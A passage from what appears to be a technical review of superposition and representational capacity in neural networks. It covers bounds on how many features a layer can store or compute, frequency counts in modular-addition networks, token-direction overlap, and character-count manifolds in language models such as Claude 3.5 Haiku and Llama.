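The argument counts the orders in which the network could have to output the results for m fixed pairs of inputs. There are m! orders, and each defines a different function, so each needs its own setting of the parameters. Distinguishing m! settings takes log₂(m!) bits. Three outputs have six possible orders, which take three bits to distinguish, while a million outputs take about 18.5 million bits.

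If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m parameters to compute m features. A layer that connects d neurons to d neurons has d² weights, so with a fixed number of layers, d² must grow at least as fast as m log m. At width 4,096, one layer has 16.8 million weights, which allows about a million computed features, ignoring constants. Doubling the width only about quadruples that number, whereas it squares the number of directions that fit at a fixed overlap.

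Allowing mistakes does not remove the limit. Adler and Shavit select a large set of orders that differ from one another in many places, so one can identify which order a network was set to compute even if many of its answers are wrong. The proof relies only on the length of the parameter description, so it works for any activation function and any pattern of connections.

They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with order √m log m neurons. Each output gets its own random subset of neurons, and both of its inputs feed every neuron in that subset. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the total it receives and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The subsets overlap, so other outputs add some noise. Averaging over the subset reduces that noise, and a threshold removes the rest.

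The basic construction allows only two active inputs. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width required by a factor of order k2^k log m. For k = 20, the k2^k part is about 21 million, compared with 8 for k = 2. Another method may need less width, but here again the number of active features matters far more than the number stored.

### What the computing limit covers

The figure of a million features at width 4,096 assumes one bit per weight and a single layer. If each weight held 16 usable bits, the same calculation would allow about 12 million features, and more layers would raise the figure further.

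A more basic restriction is that the theorem applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A particular function may need far fewer parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that combines every possible pair of inputs. When the number of inputs is very large, this network can be much narrower than the bound suggests, because there is no need to specify which pairs to combine or in what order. If the outputs may come in any order and some errors are allowed, the proven minimum also drops, from order m log m bits to order m.

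A trained language model computes one function, so the theorem does not directly limit it. Adler and Shavit sketch how the theorem might be extended. If training the same architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text produced sufficiently different functions, the architecture would need enough parameters to represent them all. They have not proved that training produces such different functions.

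Some early measurements look compatible with the limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that the first sparse autoencoders trained on language models had dictionaries smaller than the square of the layer's width. But researchers chose those sizes before training, so they are weak evidence of how many features the models contained.

The computing limit is still the better guide to how many features a network can use. A language model has to learn its features from data and store the instructions for computing them in its weights. If those instructions have little in common, each new feature takes up more parameters, even when the activations have room for it. But one set of weights may compute many features if their instructions follow a regular pattern.

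### What training finds

All these bounds describe what some choice of weights could achieve, but training might achieve much less. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested this for storage by training a large version of the 2022 toy model with 10,000 features, all equally common and equally important, and an average of 50 active in each input.

Narrow networks left out some features completely. The features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks left out fewer features, and at a critical width the network represented all 10,000. At every width tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

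Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the interference from keeping it. The error occurs whenever the feature is active, and its size does not depend on the width. The interference grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two are about equal when the width is of order k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, and the trained networks followed this pattern. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression gives 265, and for 50 out of 100,000 it gives 380.

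These networks decode with a single linear step followed by a ReLU. Garg and colleagues showed that such a decoder must meet the k² requirement in the worst case. The networks can do better here because training reduces the average error, and the worst combinations are rare.

If the expression held for a layer of width 4,096, ignoring constants, the layer could represent about 1.8 million features with 500 active at once. With 50 active, it could represent about 10³⁷, far more than any task could have. In that case, the number of features a network used would depend on how many the task had and how many were worth learning.

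Unequal occurrence rates raise the critical width. Below that width, the network tends to keep the most common features and drop the rarest, much as the utility ranking predicts, but it still keeps more features than the layer has dimensions. The two views therefore differ on when a layer becomes crowded, but not on which features it then drops. The toy model supports the geometric answer, but it may exaggerate how readily real networks store features, because its training rewards reproducing every feature, whereas a language model benefits from a feature only if it improves a prediction.

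For computation, the evidence from training is more mixed. Adler and Shavit's method gives each output its own subset of neurons, and they report that later work found small networks using this method after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model trained on a similar problem. The model does not approach Adler and Shavit's theoretical limits, because its number of neurons is restricted but it has more parameters than it needs.

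Other experiments show that the amount of sharing can depend on how training measures error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In an early experiment, such a network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but the advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues (2026) removed an unintended mixing of the features from the target. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the corrected task. A network trained with the usual squared error computed half the features and dropped the rest. One trained with the error raised to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, spread its neurons over all 100 features, although its outputs were on average about a fifth too weak.

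## Whether the task or the training procedure decides the number

Adding a trainable embedding to the networks of McCracken and colleagues cut the number of frequencies from about 30 to a handful on the same task, so the task alone cannot determine the number. Several experiments from 2026 vary the training settings separately, but most measure something related to the number of frequencies rather than the number itself.

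### Weight decay and the modulus

In the scaling experiment of McCracken and colleagues, the modulus, the width and the weight decay all changed together. In September 2026, Kam and colleagues published an experiment that varied them independently. They used eight prime moduli from 23 to 113, fourteen widths from 8 to 128 neurons and seven strengths of weight decay from 0 to 4, with three random starts at each setting. The networks had one layer of squaring neurons and no embedding, and they trained on half of all pairs.

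The loss on unseen pairs fell exponentially with width towards a small floor. Each extra neuron removed about 16 percent of the loss above the floor at a weight decay of 0.1, about 11 percent at 1, and only 0.4 percent at 4. The exponent for this rate changed by a factor of 47 between weight decays of 0.1 and 4. It changed by a factor of only 1.10 between moduli 47 and 113, which is within the variation between random starts. Kam and colleagues conclude that weight decay, not the modulus, sets the rate.

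The two factors are not directly comparable, because weight decay varied by a factor of 40 and the modulus by only 2.4. Most of the effect also comes from raising weight decay from 2 to 4, which cut the exponent about sixteenfold. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the exponent only about threefold. More importantly, the exponent measures how fast the loss falls as networks get wider. Weight decay could change that rate without changing the number of frequencies, for example by weakening them all equally.

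Kam and colleagues also measured the width at which networks reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. This width fell from 34.1 neurons at modulus 23 to 26.6 at modulus 113. If networks needed a fixed number of neurons for every available frequency, the width would have risen about fivefold.

They attribute the fall to the supply of data. Networks at modulus 113 had almost five times as many training pairs per available frequency as those at modulus 23, so they should overfit less. They tested this explanation on ReLU networks, where the modulus did affect the rate. The exponents for moduli 47 and 113 differed by 61 percent on average, and the smaller modulus needed 79 to 88 neurons, while the larger needed 23 to 58. When the researchers trained on 80 percent of the pairs instead of half, the gap between the exponents almost disappeared and the required widths became nearly equal.

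The explanation works less well for the squaring networks. When trained on half of the pairs, they needed 14 percent more neurons for modulus 47 than for modulus 113. When trained on 80 percent of the pairs, they needed 30 percent more, although the extra data should have narrowed the gap. Something besides the amount of data must therefore help reduce the width as the modulus grows.

### Frequencies picked at random

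Kam and colleagues did count frequencies at a weight decay of 1, and a very simple model predicts most of what they found. Suppose each of h neurons settles on one of K frequencies at random, regardless of the others. A particular frequency goes unused only if every neuron misses it, which has probability (1 − 1/K)^h. The expected number of frequencies in use is therefore

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^h)

This is an occupancy model, the same calculation that gives the number of boxes with at least one ball after h random throws. The table applies it to a network with 512 neurons.

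| Modulus | Available frequencies | Expected number in use |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 11 |
| 113 | 56 | 56 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 321 |
| 4,013 | 2,006 | 452 |

The number of frequencies grows in proportion to the modulus when the modulus is small, but levels off when it is large because 512 neurons cannot cover more than 512 frequencies. A researcher could therefore find proportional growth or very slow growth in the same kind of network, depending on the range of moduli tested. The formula does not account for what addition requires. In the last row, almost 90 percent of the frequencies in use would have only one neuron, which is too few to cancel the unwanted terms. Such a network would probably add badly, and further training might change its frequencies.

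Kam and colleagues compared the model with the participation ratio of the frequencies, which gives less weight to frequencies with few neurons. The model predicts a ratio of about hK/(h + K − 1).

| Width | Modulus 23, measured | Modulus 23, predicted | Modulus 113, measured | Modulus 113, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 23.5 | 20.6 |
| 128 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 41.8 | 39.2 |

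The prediction, which has no adjustable constants, accounts for 91 percent of the variation across all 112 combinations of modulus and width. The measured values are on average 13 percent higher than predicted. Part of that gap is expected, because the formula slightly understates the average ratio even when neurons are assigned at random.

Some of this agreement would appear under almost any model, since the count has to start near the number of neurons and level off near the number of frequencies. A case between these extremes is a better test. With 64 neurons at modulus 113, the measured ratio was 29, compared with about 30 if neurons chose frequencies at random and 51 if they were spread as evenly as possible across frequencies.

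The number of frequencies also predicted performance poorly. Among networks with a ratio of about 20, the loss ranged from 0.00019 at modulus 41 to 0.49 at modulus 113. Width alone predicted the loss much better. Using every frequency gives the widest margin, but these networks seem to come close to using them all because they have many neurons, whether or not they need the margin.

Training also affects whether each neuron has one frequency, as the model assumes. In networks with over 99 percent accuracy, the typical neuron had an effective 1.14 frequencies. At weight decays of 0.25 or less, some networks averaged more than three per neuron, and none of those got above about 90 percent accuracy. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay may never settle on one frequency. Depending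 on its starting weights, it can stop responding to any input or end up responding strongly to just one pair of numbers. Both outcomes leave its weights spread equally over all frequencies. These starting weights have a positive probability, but the proof does not show that they are common, and it covers only a neuron trained alone.

### More neurons in use, and more frequencies

The occupancy model takes the number of neurons as given, but training can leave many of them unused. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) changes how many go unused in networks with two layers of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 31. Under ordinary training, some neurons had much smaller gradients on their incoming weights than others did, and they ended up with almost no influence on the next layer. About 84 neurons in the first layer were nearly unused, and the participation ratio of the outgoing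 weights gave an effective count of 154.

The researchers then rescaled the signals to the neurons in that layer so that all had the same size but kept their directions. The effective count rose to 254, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. When they applied this rescaling to a network that had already learned the task, its outgoing weights spread in the same way within 300 passes through the data.

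The effect came from the balance between the signal and weight decay. Rescaling only each neuron's weight decay also brought almost every neuron into use. When the researchers rescaled the signal and the decay together, keeping their ratio fixed, the network stayed as concentrated as before. A neuron evidently stays in use only if its signal is strong enough to offset the decay.

The networks still added angles. A sum of cosines fitted to the scores on the training pairs also gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The researchers describe the result as the same algorithm spread over more neurons, but the number of frequencies also changed. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs when the researchers kept only the strongest of the 15 frequencies in the first layer.

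| Frequencies kept | Ordinary training | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

With equal signals, the network needed about 12 frequencies to do roughly as well as the ordinary network did with 8. The modulus, the data and the starting weights were the same, so the training rule alone raised the number by about half. Both figures are approximate because accuracy changes gradually as frequencies are added. Individual neurons also became purer, with the share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency rising from 67 to 88 percent.

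Random choice cannot explain the rise from 8 to 12, because 154 neurons with random frequencies would already cover all 15. The researchers' transformer experiments further weaken the link between neurons and frequencies. They trained the same design as Nanda and colleagues, with modulus 113 and 512 neurons, and found an effective count of about 489 neurons with or without equal signals. Nanda and colleagues had found five frequencies in a network of this design, so a network can use nearly all its neurons but very few frequencies. If the 512 neurons had random frequencies, they would cover all 56.

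The number of dimensions a network uses also doesn't show how many frequencies it uses. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) trained networks with 512 dimensions in the measured layer on modulus 97. Four training penalties or similar methods led to generalisation, and the effective number of dimensions ranged from 378 to 443, although only 48 frequencies exist at that modulus.

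### Weight decay as a filter

*Grokking Can Be Steered* compares signal and decay throughout training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from October 2026, derives a similar threshold for individual frequencies at the start, while the weights are small. Each frequency in a neuron has three parts, one in the weights for the first number, one in the weights for the second and one in the output weights. Each part grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three parts have the same size x and their angles match, then

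dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data and the type of neuron. The frequency grows only if x is greater than λ/C. Doubling the weight decay therefore doubles the starting strength that a frequency needs. The frequencies that pass the threshold then compete for the neuron, as in the lottery ticket mechanism.

The researchers trained networks with 2,000 neurons at modulus 113 and gave a tenth of the training pairs random answers. Without weight decay, the networks memorised the training pairs, including the random answers, and failed on unseen ones. With a weight decay of 0.0005, they generalised and did not learn the random answers. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency. Training failed at a weight decay of 0.001.

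A filter like this should reduce the number of frequencies, but probably not to a handful. If 100 neurons survive and each has a random frequency, they cover about 47 of the 56 frequencies. Twenty survivors cover about 17. A network would end up with five frequencies only if about five neurons survived. The transformer at modulus 113 uses hundreds of neurons, so their frequencies cannot have been set independently, and something must have led many of them to the same few.

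### Training examples stored as features

The amount of data can change both the kind and the number of features a network stores. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited data. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, each present in about one input in a thousand, and the network had to compress them into two dimensions. With plenty of data, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

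With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples formed a regular polygon with one at each corner. In effect, every training example had become a feature. The number of features in this sense grows with the training set, even if the task stays the same.

The pentagon of general features appeared from about 5,000 examples onwards. Before that point, adding data made performance on new inputs worse for a while. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, repeated the experiment and found the switch to general features at about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He then varied how often features occurred and found that the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. Changing the weight decay did not affect when the switch happened.

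Jermyn also repeated some examples within a large dataset. In a set of 30,000, one example that appeared five times replaced one of the five general features. When more than five examples were repeated often enough, the network stored five of them and none of the general features. The total was still five, so counting alone would not have revealed the change.

The rule of ten appearances does not apply to networks trained on modular addition, where every frequency is relevant to every pair. But these networks can also memorise when they have too little data. At a weight decay of 0.1, the widest networks of Kam and colleagues got only 9 percent of unseen pairs right at modulus 23, where data was scarcest, and all of them right at modulus 113. Researchers therefore need to check that every network has generalised before comparing feature counts across task sizes, because some of the features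 they count may otherwise be stored examples.

### Why an embedding might reduce the number

None of these results directly explains why trainable embeddings reduce the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues changed only the architecture. If frequencies were chosen at random, their 1,024 neurons would cover all 30 or so with or without an embedding. The simplest networks do cover them all, but those with embeddings use far fewer.

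One possible explanation is that an embedding makes the neurons' frequencies depend on each other. Without an embedding, each neuron has its own weight for every number and can develop a frequency independently, whereas with one, all neurons receive the numbers through the same table. If one neuron uses frequency 14, training strengthens frequency 14 in the table, and therefore in the input to every other neuron. Frequencies that gain an early advantage could then spread across the layer, leaving many neurons with the same few. This is a conjecture, but it would explain the pattern, which independent filtering cannot.

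Weight decay could add to the effect, even at the same strength. With an embedding, the weights that connect numbers to neurons are the product of two tables. A standard result in matrix theory shows that penalising the squared entries of both tables amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction. Suppose the product has total squared strength S, spread evenly over m frequencies. These span 2m directions, each with strength √(S/2m), so the singular values add up to

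√(2mS)

At the same total strength S, the penalty for 30 frequencies is therefore about 2.4 times the penalty for five. Without an embedding, the penalty on these weights is proportional to S and does not depend on the number of frequencies.

This argument about products does not cover networks with a second layer of neurons and no embedding. McCracken and colleagues found only a handful of frequencies in those networks too. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had the same layout but needed about 8 of their 15 frequencies under ordinary training. A second layer may therefore have a weaker or less consistent effect than an embedding.

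A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. It would use one width, one learning rate and one length of training throughout, with enough neurons (8,192, for example) to cover every frequency by chance. Training on all pairs would let the researchers switch off weight decay without causing failures on unseen pairs. They would then compare four kinds of network at moduli such as 59, 251 and 1,009:

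- no embedding
- one trainable embedding for all neurons, with weight decay
- one trainable embedding for all neurons, without weight decay
- a separate trainable embedding for each of several groups of neurons, without weight decay

If the number of frequencies rose sharply when the researchers removed weight decay, the penalty on the two tables would be the likely reason it had been low. If the number stayed low with one embedding but rose with the number of separate embeddings, the shared table would be the better explanation. Comparing the three moduli would also test the logarithmic view, because width and weight decay would not change with task size. If the number still grew slowly in the networks with one embedding, and by similar amounts with and without weight decay, the growth would have to come from the modulus.

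## Whether a larger vocabulary or number range needs more directions

In a language model, the vocabulary and the range of numbers can grow separately, unlike the answers and inputs in modular addition. Each new token adds a direction, but the layer hardly has to widen to hold it. Numbers share directions instead. Several language models represent 150 character counts on a curve that lies almost entirely within three to six dimensions. It is not yet known how many dimensions a longer range would need.

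### Tokens as features

In its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activations with that token's direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, treats tokens as features. There are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

The researchers first studied the effect of overlap in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They used 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100, and an average of one active feature per input. The i-th most common feature occurred at a rate proportional to 1/i^α. Ordinary weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to almost nothing. A reversed form of weight decay, which pulled every direction towards length 1, made the network represent all the features.

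Under weak superposition, where the network keeps only about as many features as it has dimensions, the loss is proportional to the total occurrence rate of the features it leaves out. In the ideal case with α above 1, the loss falls with width as a power law with exponent α − 1. If α is 1.5, for example, a layer has to be four times as wide to halve the loss.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature and its errors come from interference. When one feature is active, the squared error in reading another is roughly the square of their overlap. Squared overlaps average about 1/d in a layer of width d, so doubling the width halves the loss. In larger toy models with 10,240 features, the exponent for this fall in loss barely depended on how occurrence rates declined with rank. The fitted exponent was 1.01 for an exponential decline, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a straight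 line.

This no longer held when the rates were very unequal, and the exponent rose to about 2(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 2. The researchers suggest that roughly the d²/2 most common features get well-separated directions, while the rarer ones share the remaining space. At width 10, only about 50 of the 1,000 features would get a well-separated direction. At width 100, there would be room for all of them.

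### Measurements on open models

The researchers then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters. Every token had a direction of substantial length, and the average squared overlap between directions was roughly 1/d. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that falls as a power of width, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a model family DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, the value expected under strong superposition.

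The matching exponent alone can't show that overlap between tokens causes the loss. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so an untrained model would pass the same test. Wider models are usually deeper as well, and the paper acknowledges that the loss from limited depth might fall at a similar rate.

These measurements also don't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is about three times as large as the other families', but its training data also differed, and the fit used separate constants for each family. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) made a more controlled comparison by changing the final width of a small network trained on simplified children's stories. One version had 64 dimensions, fewer than the number of tokens, and another had 128, more than the number of tokens. Both learned much the same arrangement of contexts, though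 training took longer with 64 dimensions.

### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on how much V directions of length 1 must overlap in d dimensions. The proof uses a table with a row and a column for every direction, where each entry is the overlap between two of them. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to V. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which also add up to V. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal V/d, so it is at least V²/d.

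The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the table's entries. The diagonal accounts for V of this total, which leaves at least V²/d − V for the V(V − 1) other entries. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of their average square, so it is at least

√((V − d) / (d(V − 1)))

With 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this is √(45,904 / (4,096 × 49,999)), or about 0.0150. The table also shows V/d − 1, the smallest possible average across tokens of the sum of a token's squared overlaps with all other tokens.

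| Tokens | Lower limit on the worst overlap | Lower limit on the total squared overlap per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0120 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.0150 | 11.2 |
| 250,000 | 0.0155 | 60.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0156 | 243.1 |

Increasing the number of tokens fivefold raises the lower bound on the worst overlap by only 3.5 percent. Widening the layer from 4,096 to about 4,383 dimensions would cancel the increase. The bound never exceeds 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, no matter how many tokens there are. For 4,096 dimensions, that maximum is 0.0156.

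Directions can meet the bound exactly only if all pairs overlap equally, which is impossible for more than d(d + 1)/2 directions. At width d = 4,096, this limit is about 8.4 million, far more than any vocabulary. Training may not find such an arrangement, but the worst overlap among random directions also grows slowly, from about 0.096 for 50,000 tokens to 0.104 for 250,000.

So geometry gives little reason to widen a layer when the vocabulary grows. But the bound only limits the overlap of the pair of directions that overlaps most, and the total squared overlap grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The softmax function also adds up the exponentiated scores of all the wrong tokens. If they all scored 0, the right token would need a score of 15.4 to reach 99 percent probability among 50,000 tokens and 17.0 among 250,000. A model can make up this difference with slightly larger weights.

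The bound also gives all tokens equal weight. The researchers found that token occurrence rates fall roughly as 1/rank. If this pattern continued, the 200,000 tokens added by expanding the vocabulary from 50,000 to 250,000 would together make up about 12 percent of the text, and each would appear on average about once in 1.6 million tokens. A model could let these rare tokens overlap heavily without much effect on its average loss. Some overlap is also useful. "Cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training tends to draw their directions together.

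The number of tokens is also a poor proxy for the number of things a model represents. The paper calls the mapping naive and notes that the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. For example, a model may have represented axolotls long before it gained a token for "axolotl".

### Keeping track of many tokens at once

Vocabulary size matters much more if a layer has to represent many tokens at once. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied a task where the model reads a sequence and reports how many times the last token appears in it. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4.

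If every token in the vocabulary has its own perpendicular direction, the model can add up the directions of the nine tokens in the sequence and read off the counts of a, b, c and d separately. With fewer dimensions than vocabulary tokens, directions overlap and the counts mix. If b, c and d each overlapped with a by 0.1, the five other tokens in the sequence would raise the reading for a from 4 to 4.5, halfway to 5. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this method produces an error of order √n on some sequences of length n when the vocabulary is at least twice the width.

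Researchers trained small transformers with different widths, vocabularies and sequence lengths to count tokens, and report that accuracy dropped sharply once the vocabulary exceeded the width. Models from Google's Gemini and Gemma families also counted worse when the text contained more kinds of token. Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying vocabulary and width together, but it measured accuracy and did not count the dimensions the networks used.

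Other methods of counting need less width. If a model attends only to copies of the last token, it can count them with a width of order log V, but it needs more neurons as the sequence gets longer. Because counts are whole numbers, a network can also tolerate small errors, and *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses the Welch bound to estimate how wide a layer must be to keep the overlaps within that tolerance. Counting with a plain sum therefore needs about one dimension per token, but other ways of counting may not, and predicting a single next token is even less likely to.

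### Character counts on a curve

The most detailed evidence on number range comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or scanned articles. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the line width and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't include their character counts.

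The researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay on a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six dimensions. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a shape in activation space that represents a continuous quantity and can't be reduced to one direction. A weighted sum of the activations still predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a single direction.

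Ten latents from a learned dictionary together covered the curve. One was active at counts of about 35 to 55, another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths indicated the count's position between them. The researchers could reconstruct the curve closely from these ten latents alone, with slight kinks.

The model uses these six dimensions to predict line breaks. When the researchers deleted all six, its predictions of line breaks became much worse, while its predictions of other tokens hardly changed. When they replaced the six coordinates with their averages for a different count, the model moved its line breaks to match that count.

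### Why the curve bends

If the model stored the character count along one direction with equal spacing, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their activations between layers, which would erase most of these differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, which is a poor fit for a model whose counts are uncertain by about five characters.

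A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts far apart. Suppose a model places the 150 counts once around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring counts are then 0.042 apart. The model could add a second circle on which the counts go around five times, and shrink both circles so that each count's vector still has length 1. Neighbours would then be 0.15 apart, more than three times as far. The counts 42 and 72 would fall on the same point of the second circle, but on different points of the first. The two circles are Fourier frequencies 1 and 5, as in the modulus 13 example, and together they take up four dimensions.

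The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In this example, the similarity is 0.99 for neighbouring counts, about −0.1 for counts 15 apart and 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound, which they call "ringing", in Claude. They also reproduced it without a language model by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve.

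The extra dimensions also help the model compare two numbers. An attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text, can rotate the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest just before the end of the line. With one direction, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking at a particular distance from the end.

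A longer range might not need more dimensions, since the curve could bend more tightly within the six it already has. With a long enough range, though, the points for very different counts would end up too close together. If the points have to stay a fixed distance apart, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions would only have to grow with the logarithm of the range. A trained network may well use more dimensions than this minimum.

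Claude's representations give mixed evidence on the effect of range. Two dimensions captured 92 percent of the variance for the number of characters remaining, which the researchers measured up to 40. They attribute the lower number of dimensions to the shorter range. But three dimensions captured only 70 percent of the variance for the lengths of individual tokens, which ran from 1 to 14 characters. The measurements come from different parts of the model, so something other than range could explain both results.

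### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on several open models, with all text wrapped at 150 characters per line. The middle column shows how well a weighted sum of activations predicted the count.

| Model | R² of the prediction | Variance in the first three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 93.9% |
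| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Layer width seems to have little influence. Llama's layers are more than five times as wide as those of the smallest Pythia model, but both concentrate the count in three dimensions. GPT-2 is the exception, and it also does poorly at the task. Its largest version predicted only about 20 percent of line breaks correctly, compared with 64 percent for the much smaller Pythia 410M.

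Claude needed six dimensions to reach a similar share of the variance. One possible reason is that it counts more precisely. A model with blurrier counts doesn't have to separate neighbouring counts as sharply, so it can represent them on a smoother curve, which takes fewer dimensions. If so, the number of dimensions depends on precision as well as range, and a study that varied only the range could miss a change in precision.

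Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, measured other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Quantities with more values did not consistently have more dimensions.

| Quantity | Number of values | Dimensions for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 |
| Indentation of computer code | 6 | 2–3 |
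| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 9 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity takes fewer dimensions if the model can compute it from the current token. The bracket result is less clear than it looks in the table, because in one Gemma model the activations for depth 0 differed clearly from the rest, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. The single dimension may therefore mostly encode whether any bracket is open. A small number of dimensions can mean either that a model represents a quantity efficiently or that it barely represents it.

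The number of directions probably also depends on how the model uses a number. In the OLMo experiments of *Why Larger Models Learn More*, one direction was enough to compare 100 ordered tokens because the task only required knowing which came first, but line breaking requires the model to detect when two numbers are nearly equal. According to *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), language models represent different kinds of order, such as number sequences and size adjectives, in separate groups of dimensions. Learning a new kind of quantity might therefore add more dimensions than extending the range of one the model already represents.

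### Longer ranges and repeating patterns

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a longer range. They described how Llama 3.1 8B represents character counts using an ideal helix that rises steadily and turns once every 155 characters. For counts from 20 to 150, the helix explained 69 percent of the variance in the three dimensions they measured. When they extended the range to 300, this fell to 18 percent because the model's actual curve did not make a second turn in those dimensions.

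The limit of 150 characters came from the researchers' fitting data, and Llama had presumably seen longer lines in its original training, so the poor fit doesn't mean that the model can't represent higher counts. Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to follow the helix more closely on lines of up to 150 characters. The helix still explained only 34 percent of the variance over the longer range, but the average error in placing line breaks on lines of up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

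The period of 155 may come more from the method than from the model. T-Tech found almost the same period in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and that period is close to the line width used in its tests. Principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth curve into waves whose length depends on the range sampled. With counts up to 300, the same analysis might have produced a helix with a period of about 300.

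The repeating patterns for written numbers are harder to explain away because they match the decimal system. When Llama works out which month comes a given number of months after another, it represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The period of 10 gives the last digit, and the longer periods help identify the tens. If this pattern continued, each extra digit would add a few more periods, such as 200 and 500, so the number of periods would grow with the logarithm of the range. This is an extrapolation, and Llama may not need more periods for larger numbers, because it splits numbers with more than three digits into several tokens.

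A few periods seem to be enough for this task. When Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model to sharpen the circles for four periods, its accuracy rose from 36 to 73 percent. Sharpening only the period-2 circle gave 63 percent, and using more than six periods gave worse results than that.

Models may also represent large numbers less precisely. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in how different the model's representations of numbers were, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 and 2,000 are as far apart as 10 and 20. This spacing would slow the growth in dimensions but make large numbers harder to tell apart.

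### Varying range and vocabulary directly

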